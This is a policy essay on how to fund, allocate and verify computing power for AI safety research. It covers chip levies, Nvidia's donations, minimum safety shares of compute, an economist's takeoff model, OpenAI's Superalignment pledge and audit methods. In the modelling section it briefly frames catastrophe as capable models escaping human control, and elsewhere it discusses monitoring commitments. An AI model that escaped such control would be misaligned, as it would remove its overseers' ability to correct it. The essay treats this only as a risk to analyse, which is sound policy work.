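That is more than four times the $50 million a year that Nvidia has promised Britain. At a rental price of $2.50 an hour, the charge would add 0.4% to the cost of a chip.

A fee on chip exports has a precedent. When the Trump administration decided to allow sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China, the president announced that the United States would receive 25%, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026). Nvidia has since stopped selling those chips in China.

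The usual objection to a compute tax is that it could hold back innovation or raise costs for businesses that use AI, as Business Report's *Economists are starting to ask whether AI should be taxed* explains. The effect would be small at one cent an hour, but many supporters want a much higher rate because they hope to slow automation or make up for lost jobs.

I think the bigger difficulty for safety research is that money from a levy would probably go elsewhere. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports on a US bill whose revenue would pay for housing, infrastructure, child care and elder care. Safety researchers would have to compete with these for a share, and a levy would not give them access to models.

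#### An allied partnership or an international laboratory

The most ambitious proposals would have governments train advanced models themselves. Belfield suggests a partnership between the United States, its allies and AI companies to carry out the largest training runs at heavily protected sites. It would start as a pilot, expand if that went well, and eventually absorb the remaining private projects. Safety researchers would then work for the same organisation that held the chips and the model weights.

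Sastry and colleagues discuss a "CERN for AI", named after the European physics laboratory whose members share the cost of machines that few could afford alone. One version would study only safety. Members could build trust by raising their contributions in stages and could withhold the next payment if they had concerns.

The scale would be far larger than that of today's pledges. At $2.50 an hour, Nvidia's British donation buys 20 million GPU-hours a year. An H100 can do roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second in a number format common in training, so a year's donation provides at most 7 × 10²⁵ operations, and fewer in practice because real training runs fall well short of a chip's top speed. That maximum is between three and four times the figure Belfield gives for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. For 2030, he considers a run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations possible, nearly 2,800 times the most a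 year's donation could provide.

The strongest objection to a CERN for AI is the power it would hold. Sastry and colleagues warn that it could be among the most radical expansions of international authority in history, and that an oppressive government might capture it. There is also no agreement on how to run such a body. Several independent teams might make faster progress on safety than one large one, because they would try different approaches.

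The same paper describes a less drastic option, a "compute reserve". A government or group of governments would buy most of the newest chips at market price and release them at a pace it considered safe. Until then, it could let people use the stored chips for less risky work, which might include a good deal of safety research. But the purchase would be enormously expensive, and the chips would lose value before they were released.

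### Do pledges lead to rules or replace them?

Supporters of voluntary commitments can argue that governments need practice before they can regulate. A law that requires independent testing is of little use if nobody outside the companies knows how to test a model or has the computers to do it. Joint research trains outside testers and shows which contract terms work.

Belfield makes a broader version of this case, expecting early arrangements to create pressure for stronger ones as participants try to close loopholes and stop others from free-riding. A company that gives up compute for safety research while its competitors give nothing has a reason to want a rule that covers everyone. Belfield also notes that the international rules on nuclear energy took decades to build.

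American policy offers some support for this view. Before 2023, the government usually learned about a new model when the public did, unless the developer chose to give notice. Biden's order made that notice mandatory. But the requirement rested on a president's order and not on a law, so it could be removed as easily as it was introduced. It lasted less than 15 months, and the government's testing centre now relies on voluntary agreements again.

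The opposing argument is that a pledge makes binding rules seem less urgent, because ministers can announce progress without passing a law. Under a pledge, the company decides how much compute to provide, for what purpose and when. A binding rule would settle these questions in public and would still apply if the company changed its mind.

Companies can give generously while they fight binding rules. In 2025 Nvidia led the lobbying against the Gain AI Act, which would have given American buyers the chance to buy advanced chips before any went to China. Eastland reports that the bill's sponsor, Senator Jim Banks, claims Nvidia spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists. Congress dropped the measure from that year's defence law despite support from members of both parties. A law that gave safety researchers priority access to chips would interfere with sales in much the same way, so chipmakers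 would probably resist it too.

None of this proves that donations weaken regulation. Nvidia promised $1 billion to the Genesis Mission in October 2026, and by early December congressional leaders had agreed to attach three new chip bills to the next defence law. If Nvidia hoped its pledge would soften Congress, it doesn't seem to have worked. But those bills are about China, so they provide little evidence about whether pledges delay domestic safety rules.

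Companies sometimes seem to take voluntary steps after a rule is threatened. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called proposed requirements for tracking chips "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, who supports the requirements, has since claimed that Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet them. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) notes that the representatives never put this in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. At the end of November, with the bill close to passing, Nvidia announced that it would require smaller cloud companies outside the United States to adopt its location-tracking software. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that the bill influenced the decision.

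Neither side has a strong case on this evidence. I think a pledge is more likely to help bring about rules when it leaves behind something a regulator can use, such as a published test or a team that knows how a developer's cluster works. Joint research can do that, but credits leave the regulator with little once researchers have spent them, unless somebody designs the programme to leave more.

### When the donor sells chips

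Government institutes mostly test models, so an AI developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic that donates compute is helping the people who will judge its main product. Nvidia has less to fear from those tests. Its largest conflict with governments is over where it can sell its chips.

Two of the three bills before Congress would affect those sales directly. The AI Overwatch Act would stop chipmakers from selling chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell generation to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. The Chip Security Act would require a way to check that exported chips have not been diverted. Congress had not passed the defence law as of early December 2026, but it has passed one every year for more than half a century.

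A lot of money depends on these rules. Eastland reports that Nvidia earned $2.4 billion from sales of less advanced chips to China in the three months to October. That is 48 times its yearly donation to Britain. Nvidia has told investors to expect no more revenue from China, so the bills may cost it less than that figure implies. Even so, a donation could pay for itself if it made a favourable export rule even slightly more likely.

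This is an unlikely motive for the British donation, because Britain doesn't write American export rules. It is a more plausible motive for the $1 billion for the Genesis Mission, which is a programme of the US government. Officials would also keep considerable discretion. Rehman (2026), a blogger who disclaims any legal expertise, points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the March 2026 version offers several ways to secure a chip, including inspections and location signals, and lets the Commerce Department choose. The choice would matter a great deal to Nvidia, and the same department houses the government's AI testing centre. There is no public evidence that the pledge has influenced any of the department's decisions.

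The donation could also leave a gap in the research. A project on how to track Nvidia's chips, or how to limit the size of the clusters they form, might not fit the donation's stated themes. The team would also be asking Nvidia for help with rules that its trade association has opposed. A public machine such as Isambard-AI would suit the project better, because Nvidia has no say over who uses it.

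## Should AI developers reserve a fixed share of their compute for safety research?

A minimum share would require an AI developer to use a stated percentage of its compute for safety research. Unlike a donation of a fixed sum, the amount would grow as the company's compute grew. No law appears to require such a share, and Gan points out that the accord President Trump and six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026 doesn't include one. People who favour a minimum disagree about how large it should be, and about whether the compute should be taken from serving customers or from developing stronger models.

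### Proposals for a minimum

In a 2024 article in *Science*, Yoshua Bengio and his co-authors called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. Budgets include salaries, and "ethical use" covers more than safety research, so a company could meet the target without reserving any chips. In 2023, OpenAI had pledged 20% of its compute to one safety programme.

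The most detailed proposal is *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026), by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The group suggests that the US government set minimum shares of compute for two uses. Developers might have to use at least 70% to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research, which would leave at most 5% for making models more capable. The group developed these ideas in about a week and calls them tentative. It would apply strict limits by the time AI can fully automate software engineering. Its members' median forecasts for that date range from 2027 to 2030.

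The 25% is therefore part of a plan to slow AI development. A company couldn't free up this compute by turning customers away, because customers would have their own minimum share.

Companies would have to publish the results of work done on the safety compute, and nearly all of the code. The group would allow some exceptions, for instance for code that reveals how a company builds its models. A company that used this compute to improve its products would have to share the improvements with its competitors, so it would gain little. That would spare auditors much of the difficult job of telling safety work from capability work. But companies might keep their newest methods out of the experiments to avoid revealing them, which would make the results less relevant to the models they sell.

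The AI Futures Project would first require AI developers to spend at least about 5% of their compute on safety research, a share low enough to do little harm even if companies spent all of it on capability research instead. It would raise the minimum to perhaps 25% once the rules worked. Companies could also meet the requirement by donating compute to outside safety nonprofits.

The group would rather limit the risk each company creates, as estimated by independent assessors, than require a fixed share of compute for safety research. Holding capability research to a constant percentage of compute gains most of the extra time while models are still fairly weak, but the group thinks time is worth more later, when models are more dangerous and can also help with safety research. Still, auditors can measure a percentage of compute more objectively than they can estimate risk, and a government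 would find it harder to use the rule against a company it disliked. Limits on near-term risk might also give companies too little reason to do safety research that takes years to produce results.

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a related argument for slowing AI development and using the time gained for safety research, according to Gan. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Trump rejected new rules, while the heads of OpenAI and Nvidia argued that companies would pace themselves.

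The case for slowing down is that some safety work takes time however many chips a team has. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, an essay by an Anthropic employee writing in a personal capacity, argues that developers need enough time at each stage to make the next one safe. A reserved share of compute can speed up experiments, but it can't do much to shorten a study that has to follow users for six months.

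The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, prefers a conditional rule. IFP's *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D* proposes incentives for companies to move compute and staff into safety research or customer services only after automated AI research crosses a set risk threshold. This would spare companies from diverting resources if the danger never arose. But a safety team that suddenly received many more chips might not have the people or experiments ready to use them.

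### How much goes to safety now

The best public figure comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (2026). Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that safety work used about 6% of the company's AI research and development compute in the week of 13 to 20 July 2026. For AI-driven research, the share was about 12%. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* adds that the company considers both figures conservative, and that some safety research relies more on people than on chips.

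One week is a weak basis for a yearly average, since a single large training run could change the result. Gan also notes that the figure relies on best-effort labels. Nobody outside the company appears to have checked them.

The 6% is a share of research compute, so safety's share of all the company's compute is lower. In the accounts that Anthropic filed in October 2026 before selling shares to the public, at least 73% of its compute spending in the first half of the year went to something other than paying customers. If research made up 73% of the total, safety would get about 4.4%:

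- 0.06 × 0.73 ≈ 0.044

This is only a rough guide, because the 73% also includes free users and other internal work, and it measures dollars rather than chips. But it suggests that a 5% minimum would require Anthropic to devote little more to safety research than it already does, while a 25% minimum would require more than five times its current level.

No comparable figure for OpenAI or Google DeepMind appears to be public. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* uses a language model to sort companies' publications into safety and other research by title. Publication counts are a poor substitute for compute figures, since a short theoretical paper counts as much as a report on a huge experiment.

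### A model of where the compute should come from

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, has built a mathematical model of how an AI developer divides compute between customers and capability research. It follows one developer from when AI can automate software engineering until AI outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At full speed, this "takeoff period" lasts 18 months. The developer's compute doubles every six months, and in the reference case it devotes 50% to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers.

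A regulator then tries to minimize the chance of a catastrophe, meaning a permanent loss of human control over AI. It must keep customers' losses within a limit and can't delay any level of capability by more than 12 months.

#### From compute to risk

Gan assumes that the speed of capability research rises with the square root of the compute it uses. If a developer halves the share of its compute that goes to this research, progress at a given date and level of capability slows to about 71% of its former speed. The takeoff then ends after 22.1 months instead of 18, a delay of only about four months, because the developer's total compute keeps growing.

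Some of the danger builds up every month, because a capable model has repeated chances to escape control. The rest comes with each step up in capability, however long the step takes. Slower research therefore gives the first kind of danger more months to build up but doesn't change the danger of each step. Safety knowledge reduces both kinds by the same proportion.

Half of the safety learning in the reference case needs no reserved compute, for instance because the developer learns from studying models already in use. The other half depends on the safety share:

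- learning speed = ½ + ½ × √(safety share ÷ 5%)

Almost tripling the share, from 5% to 14.8%, makes learning only about 36% faster. This advantage accumulates, however. The danger is hardly any different in the first weeks, but by the end of the 18 months it is about 43% lower than with a 5% share, using Gan's figure for how much each month of safety research achieves.

#### What customers can lose

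Gan compares the two sources of compute by the value customers lose under each. The value of AI services rises with the square root of the compute behind them, so halving customers' compute reduces that value by about 29%. Better models also make the services more valuable.

The "service budget" is the most that customers may lose. In the main case it is 11.5% of the value they would have received during the takeoff, or about two months' worth. If capability research keeps its 50%, the largest constant safety share follows from the budget:

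- Customers keep 1 − 0.115 = 0.885 of the value.
- That takes 0.885² × 45% ≈ 35.2% of the compute.
- Safety research gets 100% − 50% − 35.2% ≈ 14.8%.

With this share, the probability of catastrophe falls from the assumed 75% to about 58%. Capability advances exactly as fast as before.

#### Customers or capability research?

The developer could instead take the extra safety compute from capability research. Starting from the 14.8% share, another percentage point taken from research reduces the total danger 25% more than a point taken from customers, because slower progress leaves more time to learn before each new level of capability. But each point taken from research delays the end of the takeoff by 0.11 months, or about three days.

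Customers pay for that delay too. They wait longer for better models, and for the compute that capability research no longer needs once the takeoff is over. The cost of waiting depends on how much of that compute they could use:

| Customers' share of compute after the takeoff | Rise in service value when it ends | Danger removed per unit of lost services, if customers give up compute | The same, if capability research does |
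|---|---|---|---|
| 95% (they can use all of the freed compute) | 64% | 0.084 | 0.062 |
| 45% (they can use none of it) | 13% | 0.084 | 0.111 |

The two sources cost the same when the end of the takeoff raises the value of services by about 34%. Since value rises with the square root of compute, the customers' share has to grow from 35.2% by a factor of 1.343², to 63.5%. Customers are the cheaper source if they would get more than 63.5% of the compute after the takeoff, and capability research is cheaper if they would get less.

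"Cheaper" here means customers lose less service for the same reduction in danger. The model has no prices, so we can't use it to work out whether customers or the company's shareholders would pay.

#### Why spend early?

The developer gets more safety from a safety share that starts high and then falls than from a constant one, with no greater loss of service to customers. A simple two-stage plan gives safety research 25.8% of compute until capability has covered 30% of the distance to the endpoint, and 5% after that. This lowers the probability of catastrophe to about 52%. A twelve-stage plan that starts with more than a third of compute in safety research lowers it to about 51%.

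What developers learn from safety research early on helps protect against every danger that comes later. Reserving compute for that research early also takes less away from customers, because the developer has fewer chips and weaker models to serve them with at that stage.

However, the early period lasts for most of the takeoff because progress is slow at first. By Gan's formula, the developer needs about 12 of the 18 months to cover the first 30% of the distance. The two-stage plan therefore puts a quarter of all compute into safety research for a year, then returns to 5% for the last six months.

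The AI Futures Project would instead raise the share over time, partly so that regulators could test the rules at a low percentage. It also expects smarter models to make later safety work more productive, whereas Gan's main case assumes constant productivity. The best plan would move safety work later relative to customer services only if productivity rose more than 3.16-fold during the takeoff, and even that might not be enough. There is little evidence on whether productivity will rise that much. A regulator could reconcile the two approaches by running the low-percentage trial before the takeoff begins.

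### How much of this follows from the assumptions?

The 75% is an assumed input to the model. The AI Futures Project offered it "for the sake of example", together with a 40% risk under strict safety rules. Gan assumes that a 12-month pause would lower the risk to 40%, then calculates how productive safety research would have to be to achieve that. The model therefore isn't evidence that safety research works, because that is one of its assumptions.

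Changing these inputs changes the results a good deal:

| Assumption | Risk at full speed | Constant safety share of 14.8% | Twelve-stage plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main case | 75% | 57.7% | 51.0% |
| A pause lowers the risk to 30%, not 40% | 75% | 51.7% | 43.2% |
| A pause lowers the risk only to 50% | 75% | 62.9% | 58.1% |
| The starting risk is 25% | 25% | 16.3% | 13.8% |
| The starting risk is 5% | 5% | 3.1% | 2.6% |

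The results are much worse if safety research is only a quarter as productive and everything else stays the same. The risk in the reference case is then 97.9%, because the 5% it devotes to safety achieves less. A share of 14.5% lowers the risk only to 96.8%. If only safety research reduces the danger after the takeoff, the same share lowers the risk from 99.98% to 99.25%.

The answer to who should give up compute depends on other assumptions:

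| Change to the main case | Threshold | Cheaper source of safety compute |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.5% | Customers if they can use all the freed compute, capability research if they can use none |
| Capability research starts with 65% of compute | 97.4% | Capability research in both cases |
| Customers may lose 34.5% of service value | 106.5% | Capability research in both cases |
| Nine-tenths of safety learning needs no reserved compute | 116.0% | Capability research in both cases |
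| Service value rises with the fourth root of compute | 239.9% | Capability research in both cases |
| Research speed rises in proportion to compute | 41.1% | Customers in both cases |
| Safety research is a tenth as productive | 38.2% | Customers in both cases |

A threshold above 100% means that capability research is cheaper no matter how much compute customers can use. The length of the takeoff matters less, since the threshold stays close to 61% whether the takeoff lasts 9 or 36 months.

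The research share is the easiest of these assumptions to compare with real companies. Once capability research takes more than about 64% of compute, it becomes the cheaper source of extra safety compute in every case. Gan collects estimates that research and development took about three-quarters of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 and half in 2025, and about 60% of Anthropic's in 2025. Gan concludes from the 73% share in Anthropic's 2026 accounts that the company should take extra safety compute from capability research. Anthropic's customers also want more compute than it can supply.

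That conclusion is plausible but uncertain. The 73% includes free users, who are also customers, so the true research share could be below 64%. Even OpenAI's share crossed the threshold within a year, so a law that fixed the source of safety compute for several years could soon be out of date.

Competition could also change the answer. The model has one developer and represents its rivals only through the 12-month limit on delay. Gan's companion paper, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), extends the analysis to competing developers and keeps the same 50% and 5% starting shares. A company that moved compute out of capability research on its own could fall behind. A legal minimum would reduce that problem among American companies but would not bind Chinese developers.

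There is a reasonable case for a trial at around 5%, since it would cost companies little and show whether the rules work. The case for 15% or 25% depends on safety research being productive enough to justify the lost services or slower progress. The model shows how much this productivity matters, but only experience with real research programmes can show whether it is high enough.

### If government researchers directed part of the share

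Gan's model treats all safety compute alike and doesn't include government researchers. The AI Futures Project would let companies donate their share to nonprofits but doesn't mention public institutes such as AISI. A law could still let an institute choose the experiments for part of the share, and Gan's formula gives a rough idea of the effects.

Suppose the safety share is 14.8% and a government institute directs five percentage points of it. Customers lose the same services whoever runs the experiments, so the cost doesn't change. The benefit depends on how much the institute learns from each chip:

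- If it is as productive as the company, learning is 36% faster than in the reference case.
- If it is half as productive, learning is 28% faster.
- If it learns nothing useful, learning is still 20% faster because of the compute the company directs.

Giving compute to a less productive institute therefore does limited harm to safety research, because the company's last few percentage points of safety compute would have added little. An institute that pursued different ideas could even achieve more than the company would with the same chips. The formula leaves out this possibility because it treats safety research as a single programme with diminishing returns.

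Five percentage points would be a large amount of compute for a public body. At the New Carlisle data centre in June 2025, it would have come to 15,000 H100s. By comparison, Nvidia's donation to British researchers would keep about 2,280 H100s running at $2.50 per GPU-hour.

A percentage would also keep pace with a developer's growth better than a fixed number of chips. If a developer's compute doubles every six months, it grows eightfold during an 18-month takeoff, and a fixed allocation that started at 5% of that compute would fall to about 0.6%. With a percentage, though, the institute would need to use eight times as many chips by the end. It couldn't hire eight times as many researchers in 18 months, so it would probably have to automate much of its work.

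An early start would be just as important, because the large safety share in the two-stage plan lasts for about a year. An institute that spent the first six months hiring staff, clearing them to see company secrets and setting up accounts would miss half of it. The government and the companies would therefore need to agree on access, security and staffing before the takeoff began.

The publication rule would also need to change. An institute that tests whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon can't publish all its methods and results. It also has no products of its own, so it has less need for a rule meant to stop companies from using safety compute to improve theirs. But if it shared a useful discovery only with the company that hosted it, that company would gain an advantage over its rivals. The institute could avoid this by sharing the discovery with all the developers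 on the same terms.

The formula would still not cover some of what a government institute does. In Gan's model, safety compute lowers the danger because researchers learn how to make AI safer. Much of an institute's work is to find out how dangerous a particular AI model is, which helps only if somebody acts on the result. If the company can release the AI model anyway, as it can under today's voluntary American agreements, even a large share of compute may do little to reduce the risk.

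## Can anyone check that promised compute is delivered and used for safety?

OpenAI made the best-known promise of compute for safety research in July 2023, and outsiders still can't verify how much the company has delivered. The wording of the promise could mean very different amounts of compute, and only people inside the company could see the records.

### OpenAI's 20% pledge

In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to superintelligence alignment (getting AI systems that are much smarter than people to do what people intend). Its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and its head of alignment, Jan Leike, led a new team for this work, called Superalignment.

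The words "secured to date" limited the promise to compute that OpenAI already had, or perhaps had on order, in July 2023, so later purchases didn't count. OpenAI also promised the compute to a problem rather than to the team, so work by the many other teams it expected to contribute could arguably count towards the 20%. Its efforts to make current products such as ChatGPT safer were separate.

Descriptions of the pledge soon omitted these limits. Leike himself wrote that "20% of compute is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023), and the South China Morning Post reported that the mission would use a fifth of OpenAI's computing power.

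Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reports that, according to one insider, OpenAI never told the team whether its promise meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or a percent or two at first and most of the compute in the fourth year.

An invented example shows how much these readings differ. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips when it makes the same pledge, and doubles that number every year:

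| Year | All the company's chips | 20% of the original chips every year | 5% of the original chips every year | 20% of all chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 20,000 | 5,000 | 20,000 |
| 2 | 200,000 | 20,000 | 5,000 | 40,000 |
| 3 | 400,000 | 20,000 | 5,000 | 80,000 |
| 4 | 800,000 | 20,000 | 5,000 | 160,000 |
| Four-year total, in chip-years | 1,500,000 | 80,000 (5.3%) | 20,000 (1.3%) | 300,000 (20%) |

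Even on the generous reading, in which 20,000 chips stay reserved throughout, safety research's share of compute falls to 2.5% by the fourth year. On the 5% reading, safety research gets a fifteenth of what 20% of all compute would provide.

The company could also reserve 1,000 chips for each of the first three years and 17,000 in the last. That totals 20,000 chip-years, the same as the 5% reading, so nobody could prove a breach until the pledge had almost ended.

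#### What the team received

About half a dozen people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never got close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Its allocation came from the company's ordinary compute budget, which managers reviewed every quarter. When the team asked for extra chips between reviews, managers routinely refused.

Leike resigned in May 2024 and wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Sutskever left the same week. OpenAI then disbanded the team, less than a year after announcing it, and moved its remaining members (about 25 people) to other parts of the company.

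OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions, and his anonymous sources disagreed about when the shortage began. Five said it got worse after Sutskever and other directors briefly removed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, while another said it had been there from the start. But Leike's statement, made under his own name, supports the main claim that the team lacked the compute it needed. It is harder to tell whether OpenAI broke its promise, because it had more than three years left to keep it and other teams' work might have counted towards it.

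Later in 2024, Altman reaffirmed a pledge to spend at least 20% of OpenAI's computing resources on safety measures, as The Decoder reported. This version has no cut-off date, so in the example above it would require 160,000 chips in the fourth year instead of 20,000. But "safety measures" is a much broader purpose than superintelligence alignment. It could include the work on current products that OpenAI had originally kept separate, and perhaps even the filters that run whenever a customer uses a model.

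OpenAI doesn't appear to have published how much compute it has provided under either version. The original four years end in July 2027.

### Was the compute delivered, and did anyone use it?

A full check of a promise like this has to establish whether the company provided the capacity, whether anyone used it, and whether that use was safety research. The evidence for each comes from different places:

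| Question | Possible evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Did the company provide the capacity? | Invoices, credit balances and reservations | Routine business records |
| Did anyone use it? | Scheduler logs and measurements of chip activity | Routine on shared clusters |
| Did the chips train a model or run a finished one? | The cloud company's view of the workload | Technically possible, but no compute pledge appears to require it |
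| Did a large training run follow agreed rules? | Monitoring on the chips themselves | Proposed |
| Was the work safety research? | Project labels and review by outsiders | Anthropic has tried labels, and the Center for AI Safety reviews projects on its cluster |

Delivery is easiest to check when compute passes from one organisation to another. Under Nvidia's donation to Britain, for example, Nvidia, the cloud companies it pays and the researchers should all have records of the same GPU-hours, so an auditor could compare their records. The auditor would need the hours as well as the bill, because $50 million can buy very different amounts of compute.

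A company that promises compute to its own staff may not create an invoice, in which case the best witnesses are the employees who were supposed to receive the compute. They may have good reasons to stay quiet. When Kahn was reporting, people leaving OpenAI had to sign agreements saying they could lose equity they had already earned if they criticised the company. Some of his sources gave this as a reason for staying anonymous. Altman said that OpenAI had never enforced the clause and that it removed such terms in May 2024.

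An auditor can check whether the compute was used by reading the logs of the cluster's scheduler. A scheduler such as SLURM, which the Center for AI Safety uses, can record who ran each job, on how many chips and for how long. Suppose a company reserves 1,000 chips for 30 days, or 720,000 chip-hours, and the logs show that jobs occupied only 400 of them on average. The recipients then used 288,000 chip-hours, even though an invoice would show full delivery. The auditor would still have to find out why. The team might have had too few experiments ready, or the company might have provided the chips before the team could get access to the model.

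A chip can also be occupied without doing much, for instance while it waits for data. Measurements of chip activity can reveal this, but high activity doesn't prove that the research is useful. A company that had to meet an activity target could repeat experiments that nobody needed.

These records also don't separate compute by purpose. Gan reports that Anthropic's October 2026 share-sale filing describes its compute as a single pool, which the company plans and assesses "on a total basis rather than by individual workload". Anthropic's 6% estimate for safety covered only one week. To get a yearly figure, an auditor would have to ask Anthropic to keep new accounts or reconstruct the figure from the logs of a very large number of jobs.

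#### What cloud companies and chips can reveal

Many AI developers rent at least some of their machines, so a cloud company could provide independent evidence of how those machines are used. Gan cites work by Lennart Heim and colleagues finding that cloud providers can tell whether a customer is training a model or running a finished one. The two often look different from outside because large training runs keep many chips busy together for long periods and send a lot of data between them, while the load from serving customers rises and falls with demand.

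This could expose some false claims. If a developer said it had spent a month training a model on filtered data, but its provider saw only finished models answering prompts, the claim would be wrong. But safety research includes both training models and running finished ones. AISI's simulated network attack runs a finished model, as a paying customer does, and the experiments by Tice and colleagues trained models from scratch, as capability research does.

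Chips could also record their own activity. Gan cites a 2023 proposal by Yonadav Shavit to monitor chips in order to verify compliance with rules on large training runs. A chip might, for example, occasionally store a fingerprint of the model it was training, which an inspector could compare with the developer's account of the run. Nvidia's location-tracking software is much simpler because it isn't meant to detect what a chip computes.

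This kind of monitoring would work better for enforcing a limit on the largest training runs than for checking a promise of safety compute, because many safety experiments are small. Sastry and colleagues point out that compute is easy to measure, but measuring it shows only how much was used, not whether the researcher was trying to make a model safer or more capable.

### Was it safety research?

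The purpose of the work is the hardest thing to check, because one experiment can serve both safety and capability. OpenAI's Superalignment team, for example, aimed to build an AI system that could do alignment research roughly as well as a person. OpenAI planned to then run that system on vast amounts of compute to work out how to align even more powerful ones.

To do that job, the system would have to come up with ideas, write code, run experiments and interpret the results. A system with those skills could probably also help make models more capable. Suppose a developer uses a million GPU-hours to train such a system for safety research, then has it work half the time on safety and half on capabilities. An auditor could reasonably count all of those GPU-hours as safety research, based on the original purpose, or half of them, based on how the developer used the system. Under the Center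 for AI Safety's rule against work that improves general capabilities, the right figure might be zero.

Nobody could tell from a log whether the compute was used for safety. The code and the chips would be the same either way, and the developer might not decide how to use the system until after the computation was finished.

Gan's model gives some idea of how much an answer would help. Gan tests 13 sets of assumptions about how safety research works, and the regulator has to fix the shares of compute before knowing which set is true. In the ten where safety work doesn't advance capability, not knowing raises the probability of catastrophe by at most 0.15 percentage points at the main service budget. When safety work does advance capability, the increase can reach 5.9 points, because such work brings better models sooner, so customers lose less, and a regulator who had known this could have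 required more safety research.

If the regulator could find out in advance whether safety work advances capability, the largest loss would fall from 5.9 points to zero. Finding out whether safety research is unproductive would not reduce it. These figures assume that the check is free and always right, which no real audit would be, and they depend on the model's high assumed risk. Still, they are a reason to pay auditors to study how safety projects affect capability, as well as to count the hours.

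#### Testing the remedies

The AI Futures Project's remedy is publication, which would work well for a new way to test models but much less well for the automated researcher. Publishing the code and weights would give everyone a tool for building stronger models, while publishing only a paper would let the company keep the valuable part. Publication also comes after the company has used the compute.

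Outside reviewers could check a project while it is running by reading the code, interviewing the researchers and asking whether the company would have paid for the same work without a safety pledge. Reviewing a developer's projects would be harder than reviewing those on the Center for AI Safety's cluster, because there could be far more of them and the reviewers would need access to secret methods. Reviewers would also need an agreed definition of safety research, or they would disagree about whether the automated researcher qualifies.

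Another option is to register the purpose of the compute in advance, as medical researchers do with clinical trials. Before using any safety compute, the team would record its question, the number of GPU-hours it expected to need and what would count as a result. This would stop a company from relabelling an ordinary training run as safety research at the end of the year. Researchers who apply for grants or shared clusters already do part of this, since they have to describe a project before they get the chips.

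Registration would be a weaker check on a project with a broad purpose. The company could truthfully register the automated researcher's purpose as "Build a system that automates alignment research" and still use the system for capability research later. Researchers also need to change direction when an experiment surprises them, so a strict register could block good work.

A condition on later use would deal with this example more directly. The developer could agree that for, say, two years it would use any model trained on safety compute only for registered safety projects. The scheduler's logs would help an auditor check where the model ran. The company's staff could still apply what they learned from building the system elsewhere, and an audit can't do much about that.

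The purpose of the compute is easier to judge in joint research than with a donation or an internal pledge, because government scientists who help to choose the question and analyse the results know what the experiment was for. They may not know what the company does with the findings, unless their agreement gives them a right to ask.

### Could the White House accord cover compute?

President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026 with the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. The accord is voluntary and one page long, according to *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring. None of the accord's main commitments mentions compute.

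The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes those commitments. Each company will:

- monitor what its models can do and how well aligned they are, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and prevent them from breaking into computer systems
- give an internal team the job of making sure that these controls work
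- have an independent external auditor or evaluator assess the controls too
- appoint an independent committee of its board to receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems

The external auditor's task is to assess "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". An auditor could do that thoroughly without asking how many chips the safety team had. The question might come up indirectly, for instance if a company's monitoring failed because the staff responsible couldn't get enough compute.

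A company could bring compute into the audit by making a minimum share of compute for safety research one of its internal controls. The commitments seem to allow this, because the accord's list of areas to monitor is open-ended. The auditor would then have to check how the company divides its compute among customers, capability research and safety research. Gan adds that the auditor would have to check whether the safety work also advances capability.

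The public might still learn very little from such an audit. Under the quoted terms, the auditor reports to a committee of the company's board and has no stated duty to publish its findings or inform the government. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord doesn't create a common government-appointed auditor or specify one testing method. Two companies could therefore claim the same safety share while counting different things.

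The signatories agreed to meet and set common standards. It would be sensible for them to agree on a definition of safety compute at those meetings, but there is no sign so far that the companies have discussed one. The accord also allows for its commitments to become law later. As it stands, it would not help anyone check Nvidia's donations, because its audits cover the companies' own models and not what they donate.

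### Could embedded evaluators do it?

Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside an AI company with access similar to an employee's. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised in September 2026 to give them permanent access. Altman said that OpenAI would make the same commitment. Anthropic publishes hundreds of pages about its models, but Amodei conceded that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit", as quoted in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026). His argument applies equally to compute.

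According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, the proposed evaluators would check whether a company follows its safety practices, report incidents, and examine a model's alignment during training. Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development* adds that they would have access to relevant tools and internal risk assessments. Neither article mentions compute budgets, but if a company adopted a minimum share of compute for safety as one of its safety practices, checking it would fit the evaluators' job.

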